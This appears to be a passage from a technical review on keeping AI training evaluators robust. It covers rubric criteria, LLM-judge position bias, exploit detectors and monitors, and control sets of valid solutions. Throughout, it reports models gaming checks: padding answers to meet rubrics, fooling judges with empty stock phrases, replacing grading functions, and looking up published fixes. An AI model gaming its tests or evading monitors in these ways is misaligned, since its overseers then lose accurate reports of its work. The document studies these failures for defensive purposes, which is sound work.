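| How the tenth item counts | Score of the valid answer |
|---|---|
| One more criterion worth one point | 9/10 = 90% |
| Penalty of three points | (9 − 3)/9 = 67% |
| Cap at 2 points out of 5 | 40% |
| Void item | 0% |

An exploit that meets the nine criteria but actually breaks the tenth item gets the same scores as the valid answer. A score of 90% hardly blocks an exploit, so owners have good reason to choose a harsher rule, which lowers the valid answer's score just as much.

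### Meeting the criteria without being good

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model can exploit a rubric even when the judge applies it correctly, because the rubric leaves out some of the ways an answer can be bad. In a medical example from *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), criteria that reward an answer for mentioning something, such as a particular fact about pregnancy, carried 90.2% of the weight. After training, a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise and less accurate.

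### Narrower wording

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) lists seven kinds of edit that make a criterion harder to exploit. One replaces "Shows good reasoning ability" with a requirement to identify assumptions, derive intermediate steps and draw conclusions that follow. This stops a confident tone from earning the point, but it also denies the point to a correct answer when the question is too simple to have intermediate steps.

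*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes a proposed criterion that required two separate reasoning steps in answers to a question about which of several numbers is prime. The criterion looked useful at first. A model edited a good answer that met the criterion so that it no longer did, but the edit removed the whole justification and made the answer worse. The researchers then started from a valid answer that the criterion would fail because it justified its choice in one step, and had the model split the justification in two. The judge found both versions equally good, so the method dropped the criterion.

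Two more of the edits in Roy and colleagues carry similar risks, because their rubrics apply to many different prompts:

- A note that citing paper titles without discussing them isn't expertise stops a model from padding its answer with references. It also marks down a plain reading list for someone who asked for one.
- A cap of 2 out of 5 for any answer containing a false claim catches fluent inventions. A literal-minded judge would also apply it to an answer that quotes a myth in order to correct it.

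In CARE, the judge also narrows criteria when it finds no exploit, to prevent future ones. For a question about music and plant growth, it changed a request for "detailed examples and specific studies" to require at least two named studies or experiments. An answer that explains one careful experiment and says the other evidence is poor would now fail. A model that can cite only one real study could pass by inventing another.

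*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats a criterion as faulty if it requires one tool, method or structure when others would satisfy the prompt. Its example of a good rubric for reading a spreadsheet file in Python rewards correct parsing without requiring a particular library. A strict criterion is fair, though, if the prompt itself requires a particular format.

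### Penalties for suspicious features

In the medical example, some criteria reward advice to consult a healthcare provider, and a model can earn those points with a stock disclaimer. If the owner responds by penalising disclaimers, an answer that tells someone with chest pain to get medical help loses points for its most important sentence. *The Hitchhikers Guide* lists marking down reasonable caveats and safety practices as a separate fault.

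A penalty can also fail a good answer because of how it is worded. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, an answer "meets" a negative criterion if it has the fault described. The description may also mention what a good answer would do, so a judge could mark the criterion as met because the answer does that, and deduct points. The judge is given long instructions on how to avoid this mistake. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, words each pitfall as something the answer avoids, so a score of 1 is always good.

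### Items that void the score

A void item can be quite safe if it describes the exploit precisely. In CARE, the model was given a prompt for a sports broadcast script and returned a Python script, which met the criterion that the output be "a script". The new void item requires the script to be for a sports broadcast and not a program, so no valid answer should fail it.

Another, riskier void item was added because a model had mixed Chinese characters into an answer to an Arabic prompt. It requires the answer to use only Arabic and avoid "unauthorized code-switching". A valid answer about software might need product names or commands in Latin letters, and the judge would have to decide whether those are unauthorised. Li and colleagues also describe a typical item that forbids characters or entities the prompt doesn't mention. It stops a model from replacing the requested character with someone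 else, but a good story could also score zero because that character has a neighbour.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a milder rule. When a check finds a known exploit in an image, it sets a positive preference reward to 0 and leaves a negative one unchanged. If the check mistakenly flags a good image with a reward of +1, the reward drops to 0, which is still higher than a bad image's −1. Avoiding the exploit earns no extra reward, so the check doesn't give the model a new way to gain points.

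### When an answer must meet every criterion

Suppose an answer must meet all k criteria to pass, and a valid answer wrongly fails each one with probability e, independently of the others. The valid answer passes with probability

$$(1-e)^k$$

If a rubric has ten criteria and each independently rejects 3% of valid solutions, about 74% of valid solutions (0.97¹⁰) pass all ten. The same share remains after ten patches that each reject 3% of the remaining valid solutions.

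| Required criteria | e = 1% | e = 3% | e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 60% |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 36% |

If e is 3%, adding four required criteria to a rubric of six lowers the share of valid answers that pass from 83% to 74%. The same formula applies to void items, even if the rest of the rubric gives partial credit.

Lowering the threshold helps a great deal. If an answer can pass with nine of the ten criteria, the probability for a valid answer becomes

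$$(1-e)^{10} + 10e(1-e)^9 \approx 96.5\%$$

But an exploit that fails only the newest criterion now passes too, which defeats the purpose of adding that criterion. The owner can instead require the new criterion and allow one failure among the other nine. About 94% of valid answers then pass, and the exploit still fails.

With partial credit and equal weights, a valid answer scores 97% on average, however many criteria there are. In reinforcement learning, partial credit protects valid answers less than this average suggests, because GRPO standardises scores within each group. If seven valid answers score 100% and an eighth wrongly fails one of ten criteria, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored zero. Partial credit does help when the group includes bad answers. If three valid answers score 100%, a fourth scores 90% and four wrong answers score 30%, the fourth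 valid answer gets an advantage of +0.77, compared with −0.77 under all-or-nothing scoring.

The errors may not be independent. If the same 3% of valid answers fail all ten criteria, perhaps because they use an approach the rubric's author didn't consider, 97% of valid answers pass. That is much better than the 74% expected from independent errors, but the other 3% would fail even with partial credit or a lower threshold. If each criterion instead fails a different 3%, only 70% pass.

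*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports a case where errors were probably correlated. Four patches for a Django issue made the same effective change and nothing else, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. Several criteria depended on the same line of settings, so one misreading could change several verdicts. The study doesn't establish which score was right.

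Correlated failures are also likely in legal reasoning, where one disputed decision affects every later step. *SoK* (2026), on grading legal answers, proposes creating separate paths for alternative solutions and judging later steps against the student's own earlier decision. This way, a student who takes an unusual position can still earn credit for reasoning correctly from it.

An owner can also remove criteria. *APTER* (2026) refined rubrics for 5,000 maths questions and deleted at least one criterion from 61.4% of them. In *Rubricon* (2026), the second round of additions lowered agreement with expert-written rubrics on one benchmark from 0.405 to 0.374, and pruning then raised it to 0.424. The uncertainty on each figure is about 0.08, so these changes could be noise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes exploitation harder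 without adding rules, but an unfair criterion would still do harm at the steps that included it.

### What researchers have measured

No study discussed here measured a rubric's false rejection rate before and after a revision meant to block exploits. The closest evidence comes from experiments that measured something else.

Roy and colleagues had a model attack each criterion 500 times with answers meant to score well while defeating the criterion's purpose. An attack succeeded if the judge gave the answer at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model, the verifier, confirmed that it was an exploit. They then revised the rubrics in two ways. One only tried to stop exploits, and the other also limited any loss of agreement between judges.

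| Rubric | Successful attacks | Agreement between judges (1 is perfect) | Judge picks the answer people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Revised, agreement protected | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Revised only to stop exploits | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |

The last column is mildly reassuring, because a revision that lowered the scores of many good answers but not worse ones would have lowered it. But it shows only which of two answers scores higher. If a revision takes three points from both, their order stays the same, but a good answer may fall below a pass mark.

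Three people reviewed 42 high-scoring answers and judged 23 of them genuine, but the verifier had labelled 6 of those 23 as exploits. Most of the six were borderline cases, technically correct but written in a suspicious style. Revising a criterion to block answers like these would penalise valid work.

Agreement between judges is even weaker evidence, because judges can all apply an unfair criterion in the same way. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure for clarifying rubrics, though it was not aimed at exploits. On a set of rated summaries, the judges agreed with each other more after the revision, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change.

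Li and colleagues come closer to measuring the harm done by mistaken void items. At each training step, a judge compared the model's highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If it found an exploit, it rewrote the criterion or added a void item. Two other models audited these decisions, and both agreed with 95.2% of them, compared with only 65.3% when the judge worked without the reference answer. The next table shows how a seven-billion-parameter model scored on three benchmarks after training with each version.

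| Rubric used in training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never revised | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Revised with a reference answer, void items | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Revised with a reference answer, items averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Revised without a reference answer, void items | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

With a reference answer, rubric items that void an answer worked better than averaging the same kind of item into the score. Without a reference answer, the revised rubric did worse than the original on two of the three benchmarks. Void items that penalised good answers could explain this, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The audit checked whether each exploit was real and whether the new item was appropriate, but didn't count the valid answers that the item later voided.

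In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) counted how often rubrics rejected valid work, though their revisions weren't meant to stop exploits. They compared two sets of rubrics for spreadsheet tasks, using 190 outputs that the benchmark's checker accepts. Rubrics written from the task and the source spreadsheet alone failed 2.6% of these outputs. When the model writing the rubrics also saw an attempted solution and the changes in the reference spreadsheet, its rubrics failed none. These rubrics also passed only 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for the first set, so a better-informed rubric can reduce both kinds of error.

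Most of that gain came from how the model first wrote the rubrics, since the unrepaired versions accepted about as few wrong outputs. Reviewing agents examined 19 repairs based on attempts by three different models and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. In 11 of the 19 cases the reference spreadsheet was wrong, so the old rubric may have been penalising correct work. But at least one repair made the rubric too lenient, so that it accepted a mistake all three models had made.

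## Model judges and position bias

Owners often add a model judge after a simpler evaluator has let exploits through. The judge makes its own errors, and some common fixes for those errors take credit away from valid solutions.

### What owners ask judges to do

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two candidates for the same task and picks the better one. Owners use this for open-ended work, partly because an answer that collects points on a checklist without being good should lose to a better answer.

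In reference-based scoring, the judge compares one candidate with a reference solution. Most model judges that check mathematical answers work this way. The reference should keep the judge from accepting fluent answers that reach the wrong result.

In an exploit review, the judge reads a submission that has already passed the tests and looks for cheating, such as expected outputs copied into the code or a search for the published fix. Unlike the hybrid evaluators for maths, which use a judge only to accept more answers, an exploit review can only turn acceptances into rejections, so any valid submission it misjudges is falsely rejected.

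### Measuring position bias

A judge has position bias if it tends to favour a candidate because of where that candidate appears in the prompt. To measure this, researchers run each pair through the judge twice and swap the order the second time. If the judge picks the same candidate both times, the order didn't change its verdict. If it picks whichever candidate comes first both times, its verdict depended on the order.

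Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measure how far a judge's choices depart from an even split:

$$\text{position bias} = |P(\text{first candidate wins}) - 0.5|$$

Every candidate comes first once, so an unbiased judge should pick the first one half the time. A biased judge can also average one half, because a preference for the first answer on some questions can cancel a preference for the second on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini mostly favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but position had a statistically significant effect on 24 of the 29.

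The flip rate, the share of verdicts that change after the swap, avoids this problem, but it can include changes that the swap didn't cause, because an undecided judge may also change its verdict when it gets the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send each original prompt twice and subtract the changes that the repeat produces. If 12% of verdicts change after a swap and 4% change on a repeat, they count 8% as bias. They also had to correct the benchmark they built on, which always showed the better answer first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked accurate.

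### What it costs to require agreement

Suppose the better of two candidates wins 85% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The judge then picks the first candidate 85% of the time when that candidate is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. The average is 62.5%, so the position bias is 0.125.

If the owner asks the judge once, in a random order, the better candidate wins 72.5% of the time and the worse one 27.5%. To prevent undeserved wins, many owners ask in both orders and count a win only if the two verdicts agree. If the two calls are independent, the better candidate wins both with probability 0.85 × 0.60 = 51% and loses both with probability 0.15 × 0.40 = 6%. The other 43% of comparisons are ties.

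| Rule | Better candidate wins | Worse candidate wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, random order | 72.5% | 27.5% | none |
| Both orders must agree | 51% | 6% | 43% |

The remaining verdicts are much more reliable, since 51 of every 57 wins now go to the better candidate. But if a tie earns nothing, the better candidate gets no credit 49% of the time, up from 27.5%. The rule removes deserved and undeserved wins equally, 21.5 percentage points of each.

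That equality is no accident of the numbers. If p and q are the better candidate's chances in the two orders, its wins minus its losses come to

$$pq - (1-p)(1-q) = p + q - 1$$

A single call in a random order gives the same difference, here 45 points. If the two orders disagree on a pair, each candidate would have had an even chance of winning it in a single call, so counting the pair as a tie lowers both candidates' expected wins by the same amount. This holds even when the calls aren't independent.

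Averaging the two orders avoids the loss. A candidate gets 1 for winning both, 0.5 for winning one and 0 for losing both. The better candidate then averages 0.51 + 0.43 × 0.5 = 72.5%, the same as with one call, but the score for a single pair varies less (the standard deviation falls from 0.45 to 0.30). I expect averaging to suit most leaderboards better, whereas requiring agreement suits an owner who is picking a few examples to trust and can discard the rest.

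Ties don't always come from position bias. An unbiased judge that picks the better candidate 72.5% of the time in either order would still give conflicting verdicts on 40% of pairs if its verdicts were independent. In the example, position bias adds only three points to that. Verdicts on the same pair are rarely independent, because an obvious difference between candidates tends to produce the same verdict in both orders. With the same 85% and 60%, ties could fall as low as 25%. Those ties would mostly be close pairs, so the agreement rule would mainly deny wins to candidates that are only slightly better than their rivals.

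For rankings built from many comparisons, an owner can also estimate the effect of order and remove it. *DIAL* (2026) describes how the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each candidate a strength θ, can include a term for order:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid i \text{ comes first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma)}}$$

When i comes second, γ changes sign. The 85% and 60% in the example give a difference in strength of 1.07 and a γ of 0.66. With γ set to zero, the better candidate would win 74% of the time. A single γ assumes that order has the same effect on every pair, which the results for GPT-4.1-mini contradict.

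### Early studies and current judges

Position bias became widely known in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues described it along with judges' preferences for long answers and for their own writing. Norman and colleagues report that early measurements found flip rates of 25% to 50%, and that swapping the order of the answers raised a judge's consistency from about 60% to 85%.

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chat answers with verdicts from human experts. These six cover the range:

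| Judge | Released | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.192 |

The judge in the worked example is therefore about as biased as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Large recent models mostly did well, but GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o, which is almost two years older. The two most biased judges also gave nearly the same verdicts when given the same prompt again, so checking only whether a judge repeats its verdicts would not reveal the bias.

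A judge's bias can also change with the task. GPT-4o-mini's bias score on MT-Bench was a modest 0.047. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, order changed its verdict on 329 samples, and on 273 of those it chose whichever summary came second. On pairs of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), it gave inconsistent verdicts in 78.7% of cases when the order was swapped, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Requiring the verdicts from both orders to agree would turn nearly four-fifths of those comparisons into ties.

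Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the same contrast. Its position bias on MT-Bench was 0.041, but when it judged each pair of summaries in both orders, it chose whichever came second both times in 794 cases and whichever came first both times in one case. Low bias on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how a judge will behave on other work.

Small and specialised judges tend to do worst. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76.2% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which compares speech recordings, SpeechJudge's accuracy differed by 29.4 points depending on the position of the right answer, slightly more than the 25 points in the worked example.

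The most recent results, from October 2026, are better for large models. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly change their verdicts when the two answers are swapped. Order still affects the verdicts of all eight typed decision models they tested, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges, which makes them attractive for training that needs millions of verdicts, but anyone who uses them still has to correct for order. The result for the large models comes from pairs in which one answer was already known to be better, and closer pairs may be harder.

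Order can also matter when a judge scores a single candidate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies judges that choose a score from a list, where a score's position may affect the choice. Its remedy, which resembles averaging, is to rotate the list so that every score appears equally often in every position.

### Length, authorship and tone

Length bias seems to have shrunk. For all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. However, they used a single set of instructions and ordinary chat answers, and training can expose weaknesses that such an audit misses. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that when models were trained to build web pages, judges that saw only source code and screenshots scored needlessly long code higher, and the models learned to write it. A judge that clicked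 through the working page didn't have this problem.

The same work tested the effect of telling a judge to be strict. Across 671 web tasks, the strict instructions lowered scores but left the ranking of eight models unchanged. As with a harsher rubric, this harms good pages that score near a fixed pass mark.

Judges may also favour their own writing, which matters most when a judge compares its own developer's model with a rival's. Using a judge from a third developer reduces the risk. Tone is a larger problem for the typed decision models. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, intending to keep the content the same, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

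### Retraining a judge to reject empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered a weakness in reference-based judges when a training run collapsed, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The model in training had stopped solving problems and was submitting only short stock phrases that introduce a solution, but the judge kept accepting them. In later tests, even single punctuation marks sometimes passed.

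To fix this, they retrained the judge. They added 20,000 negative examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution, to an existing training set of 160,000 answers, each with a verdict on whether it matched the reference. The baseline is an earlier judge built from the same seven-billion-parameter model and trained on only the original 160,000 examples.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst case | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
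|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no special training | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% | 84.3% |
| 7B judge, original examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| 7B judge, with added negatives | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% |

The added examples nearly eliminated the exploit, and accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed, falling by about half a point on one benchmark and rising by almost two on the other. Chance-corrected agreement with human graders went from 0.91 to 0.90. These results ease Zhao and colleagues' concern that so many negative examples would make the judge too likely to reject answers.

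The accuracy results don't quite show whether the judge still accepts correct answers as often, because accuracy combines false rejections and false acceptances. If half the answers in a test are valid, a 0.55-point fall in accuracy could come from a 1.1-point rise in the false rejection rate alone, or from a 3.1-point rise partly offset by a 2-point fall in the false acceptance rate. The most useful check would be to test the judge on complete, correct solutions that open with the same stock phrases, since it would reject those if it had learned to treat the phrases themselves as a sign of a wrong answer.

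A simpler defence is to leave the question out of the judge's prompt. For the 72-billion-parameter judge, this cut the acceptance rate for empty answers on a set of school arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero. But the judge may need the question to recognise a valid answer in another form, as with 45° and π/4, and Zhao and colleagues warn against leaving it out for general reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five votes was less dependable, and raised the smaller untrained judge's acceptance rate for empty answers from 12.6% to 40.4%.

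### Why a good exploit detector can remove mostly valid work

Suppose 1,000 submissions pass the tests and 40 of them are exploits. A judge that catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of valid work will remove 36 exploits and 48 valid solutions. More than half of what it removes is valid because valid solutions outnumber exploits 24 to 1.

The review still does what the owner wanted. Of the 916 submissions left, only 4 are exploits, so the share of passes that are genuine rises from 96% to 99.6%. The price is a false rejection rate five percentage points higher. Whether the judge removes more exploits than valid solutions depends on how common exploits are:

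| Exploits among 1,000 passing submissions | Exploits removed | Valid solutions removed | Share of removals that were exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 40 | 36 | 48 | 43% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

With these error rates, the review removes equal numbers of valid submissions and exploits when about 5% of passing submissions are exploits. A review that is useful early in a training run, when exploits are spreading, may therefore remove mostly valid work once the model has stopped cheating.

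### Measured false flags

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a workspace where cheating was easy. Model judges then read each final program, and people reviewed everything that a judge or another detector flagged. On 308 submissions from two agents, GPT-5 as judge wrongly flagged 3 of the 296 that weren't exploits (1%) and missed 2 of the 12 that were.

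With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 3% for the false flag rate and from 2% to 48% for the missed exploit rate. Many of the 296 had also failed the tests, so a false flag would not have changed their result. Only about 175 were both legitimate and correct. If all three false flags fell on those, the false flag rate among them, which is the rate that matters to an owner, would be 1.7%.

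Two of the three came from problems whose tests were already unfair because they accepted only one of several valid outputs. In both, the agent computed the right answer and then hard-coded the number of decimal places the tests required. The strict tests made these honest solutions look like exploits, and the judge flagged them.

Competition problems are short and self-contained, which probably makes them easy to judge. Gabor and colleagues compare their result with one from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on longer and more complex tasks. METR's judge missed the same share of exploits but wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. Only 18 of the 789 runs contained exploits. If those rates apply to all the runs, the judge flagged about 15 exploits and 35 honest runs, so most of its flags were wrong even though it correctly cleared about 95% of honest runs.

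### When a flag changes the reward

A mistaken flag does more damage in training, because it changes what the model learns. *Steering RL Training* trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let a submission replace the function that graded it. Without any defence, the trained model exploited the loophole on 79% of test problems. The researchers tried several detectors and two ways of handling a flagged response: a penalty, which cancels the reward for a correct solution, and screening, which leaves the response out of training.

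With a perfect detector, both penalties nearly eliminated the exploit, and the model learned to program at least as well as one trained without the loophole. The penalties themselves therefore did no harm. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the model learned significantly less. The judge caught 85% to 95% of exploits, but only about half of its verdicts during training were right, so it must have wrongly flagged at least about half of the responses that contained no exploit.

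Some of those were ordinary failures, and others were correct solutions that also tried to replace the grading function, so the rate for entirely honest solutions may have been lower. Even so, across all the detectors, the less accurate the detector was, the worse the model learned to program.

Screening harms valid work less than penalties do, because training ignores a wrongly flagged response instead of pushing the model away from it. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening scored 2.3 points higher than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But screening was worse at stopping exploits. Four screening runs and one penalty run ended with exploits on more than 20% of test problems.

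Even a detector with 90% accuracy may not deter exploits if the penalty is too small. In one run, a correct solution earned 3.5 and an ordinary wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5. A flagged exploit also earned 0.5, after a penalty of 3. Because the detector missed one exploit in ten, exploits averaged 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, more than an ordinary wrong answer. Raising the penalty to 4 would lower that average to −0.1, but a wrongly flagged correct solution would then earn −0.5, less than an unflagged wrong answer.

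*Beam Model Technical Report* describes giving flagged work zero reward, so a valid solution that the judge wrongly flags is treated as a failure. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of valid, passing attempts, training would treat 10,000 of every million as failures. Beam's developers generated more than 100 million attempts of all kinds in four weeks.

*The Verification Horizon* reports the largest benefit from this kind of monitoring. Its monitor reads the full record of an agent's work, including commands and network requests, and penalises signs that the agent looked up the original fix. The figures below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

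| Training | Passes without a flag | Passes with a flag | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| Tests and monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, but unflagged passes rose by twenty. The table can't show how many valid solutions the monitor flagged, because the monitor's flags determine which passes count as clean. But if every unflagged pass was valid, the first model would have the higher rate of valid passes only if more than 70% of its flagged passes were also valid. That seems unlikely for patches from runs in which the model had looked for the published fix.

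The 0.6% in the second row is harder to interpret because the monitor may rarely flag honest work, or the model may have learned to avoid whatever the monitor penalises, including harmless habits.

The choice of behaviours to penalise therefore affects how many valid solutions are rejected. In an earlier analysis of the same kind of training, reviewers labelled 21% of attempts as mining the repository's history, which can mean little more than reading the log of past changes. These attempts passed slightly less often than average, so the habit gave no visible advantage, but they made up a fifth of all passes. Giving them zero reward would have discarded every valid solution among them. Only 4% of attempts retrieved an actual copy of the fix, and their pass rate was 12 points above average. Penalising only those attempts would target the clearer exploit and put far fewer valid solutions at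 risk.

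## Control sets of known valid solutions

The owner of a tightened evaluator can test it with a control set, which is a group of submissions whose correct verdicts are already known. The owner runs the old and new versions on the set and compares their verdicts on each submission. The set needs known exploits as well as valid solutions, because an evaluator that accepts everything would make no mistakes on the valid solutions.

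### Comparing verdicts one solution at a time

Each valid control falls into one of four groups:

| Old evaluator | New evaluator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | No change |
| Accepts | Rejects | The tightening added a false rejection |
| Rejects | Accepts | The change removed an inherited false rejection |
| Rejects | Rejects | The false rejection is inherited |

Totals can hide valid controls that the old version accepted and the new one rejects. Suppose each version accepts 36 of 40 valid controls. If the new version accepts three that the old one rejected, it must also reject three that the old one accepted. This can easily happen when owners repair an unfair test and add a strict one in the same release.

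The owner should also rerun the old version of the evaluator instead of relying on its recorded verdicts. A control that depends on timing may pass only nine times in ten, but one pass was enough to include it in the set. It will sometimes fail under the new version even if nothing relevant has changed.

How the owner stores a solution affects what a rerun can detect. Zeng and colleagues store each solution as a script built from a recorded session and run it again in the patched environment, so they can also detect a patch that removes a tool the solution needs.

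### Where valid controls come from

The reference solution is the easiest control to obtain, but it doesn't always work. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating evaluators, ran the reference solutions for 66 Terminal-Bench tasks in its own environment. On 22 tasks the reference failed the task's own tests, on 10 the run produced no verdict, and on one the environment didn't build. The reference could serve as a control on the remaining 33 tasks, half the total.

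A reference can also pass its tests while contradicting the instructions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose instructions name one data file while the reference reads another. In a bioinformatics task, the instructions ask for all genes that meet a criterion, but the reference first drops two samples that the instructions never mention. If an owner required a closer match to that reference's output, a solution that followed the instructions could fail while the reference still passed.

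Solutions that the evaluator accepted earlier are more numerous and more varied, but some of them may be exploits. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing attempts. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Fable 5 passed 52 tasks, and the audit found cheating on 39 of them. If an owner stored those 52 passes as valid controls, three-quarters of the set would be exploits. Requiring every control to keep passing would then block any repair that correctly rejected those exploits.

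Someone therefore has to check each stored solution, and people don't always agree. When two of the researchers independently labelled 39 attempts, they disagreed about whether the pass was legitimate in 5 of them, and the same person was harsher each time. Their model judges matched the human labels on all 31 attempts where the two people agreed on a more detailed, three-way label. That is good evidence that the judges handle clear cases well, but it doesn't measure how well they handle the eight attempts where the people disagreed.

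Solutions from different authors or models help because each tends to repeat its own habits. Tu and colleagues asked five models to look for defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, first from the task files alone and then with an agent's program added. GPT-5.4 found 7 of the 12 confirmed defects without the program and 10 with it. Seeing a program can help because, for example, a tolerance may look reasonable until the evaluator scores a correct output whose items are in a different order. However, one of the five models found no more defects with the program, and results on a second benchmark were mixed.

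An owner can also make controls by altering the reference solution, but must then check whether each altered version is still valid. *Veritas* produced 133 altered versions of Terminal-Bench references, some with a comparison flipped. The official tests accepted 44. Of these, 15 had the same effect as the reference, and the researchers reviewed the other 29 by hand. They found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement. An owner who assumed that every altered version was wrong would have tried to tighten the tests to reject those 34 valid solutions.

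A fresh attempt by a model that hasn't seen the stored solutions is the most independent control, but it also takes the most resources. If the attempt fails, the evaluator may have rejected a valid solution, or the model may have made a mistake. If it passes, the owner still has to check that the model didn't cheat.

### Three checks on every repair

Zeng and colleagues combine several of these sources in a successor to the hacker-fixer loop. The original loop relied on one honest attempt or, on KernelBench, on the reference solution alone. In the successor, they collect solutions from weaker models and any usable reference solutions before the loop starts. They keep a solution only if it passes when replayed and a legitimacy check finds no exploit.

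Grading then moves to a separate container, and the loop alternates attacks and repairs for up to 15 rounds. The attacker can read the evaluator's code, and the fixer can change the tests, the environment and the list of files that reach the grading container. Each patch must pass three checks in order.

1. **Patch review.** A model compares the evaluator before and after the patch. It blocks the patch if it removes a real check without an adequate replacement, hides the tests, or sets a numerical tolerance narrower than the benchmark's own. It may approve a patch that relaxes an overly broad restriction.
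2. **Replay.** Every available stored solution must pass the patched evaluator.
3. **Fresh blind solve.** A model attempts the task from the original instructions alone, without seeing the reference or the evaluator's code. If it passes and the solution can be replayed, the solution joins the stored set.

If a patch fails any check, the loop restores the last accepted version and reports the reason to the fixer. If the blind solve fails, another model that can see the evaluator's code may attempt the task. The fixer can use that attempt to diagnose the problem, but even a successful attempt can't get the patch accepted.

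The stored set grows as the loop runs. On one process-management task, it went from 13 solutions to 16 over four accepted patches. Later patches are therefore tested against more solutions than earlier ones, which reduces the risk that small losses accumulate unnoticed.

A weakness of replay is that the fixer can read and run some of the stored solutions while it writes a patch, so it can adjust the patch until those particular solutions pass. The fixer is told that the solutions are only a sample and that it should test behaviour so that other approaches still work. An owner could make the test more independent by hiding some solutions from the fixer.

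On KernelBench, fixers also had to share written notes instead of importing each other's defences as they did in the original loop. Each note describes the exploit, the repair and any measured harm to legitimate solutions, and the loop adds whether the repair passed its checks. Any repair based on a note must still pass all three checks on the new task.

### What the checks preserved

GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, ran the loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, then made three honest attempts and three attacks on every task under each version of its evaluator. In the attacks shown here, Opus could read the evaluator's code.

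| Version | Benign solve rate | Tasks solved at least once | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 96.1% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading only | 94.4% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| Loop with all three checks | 91.2% | 98.0% | 63.1% |
| Loop without replay | 87.6% | 93.1% | 65.7% |
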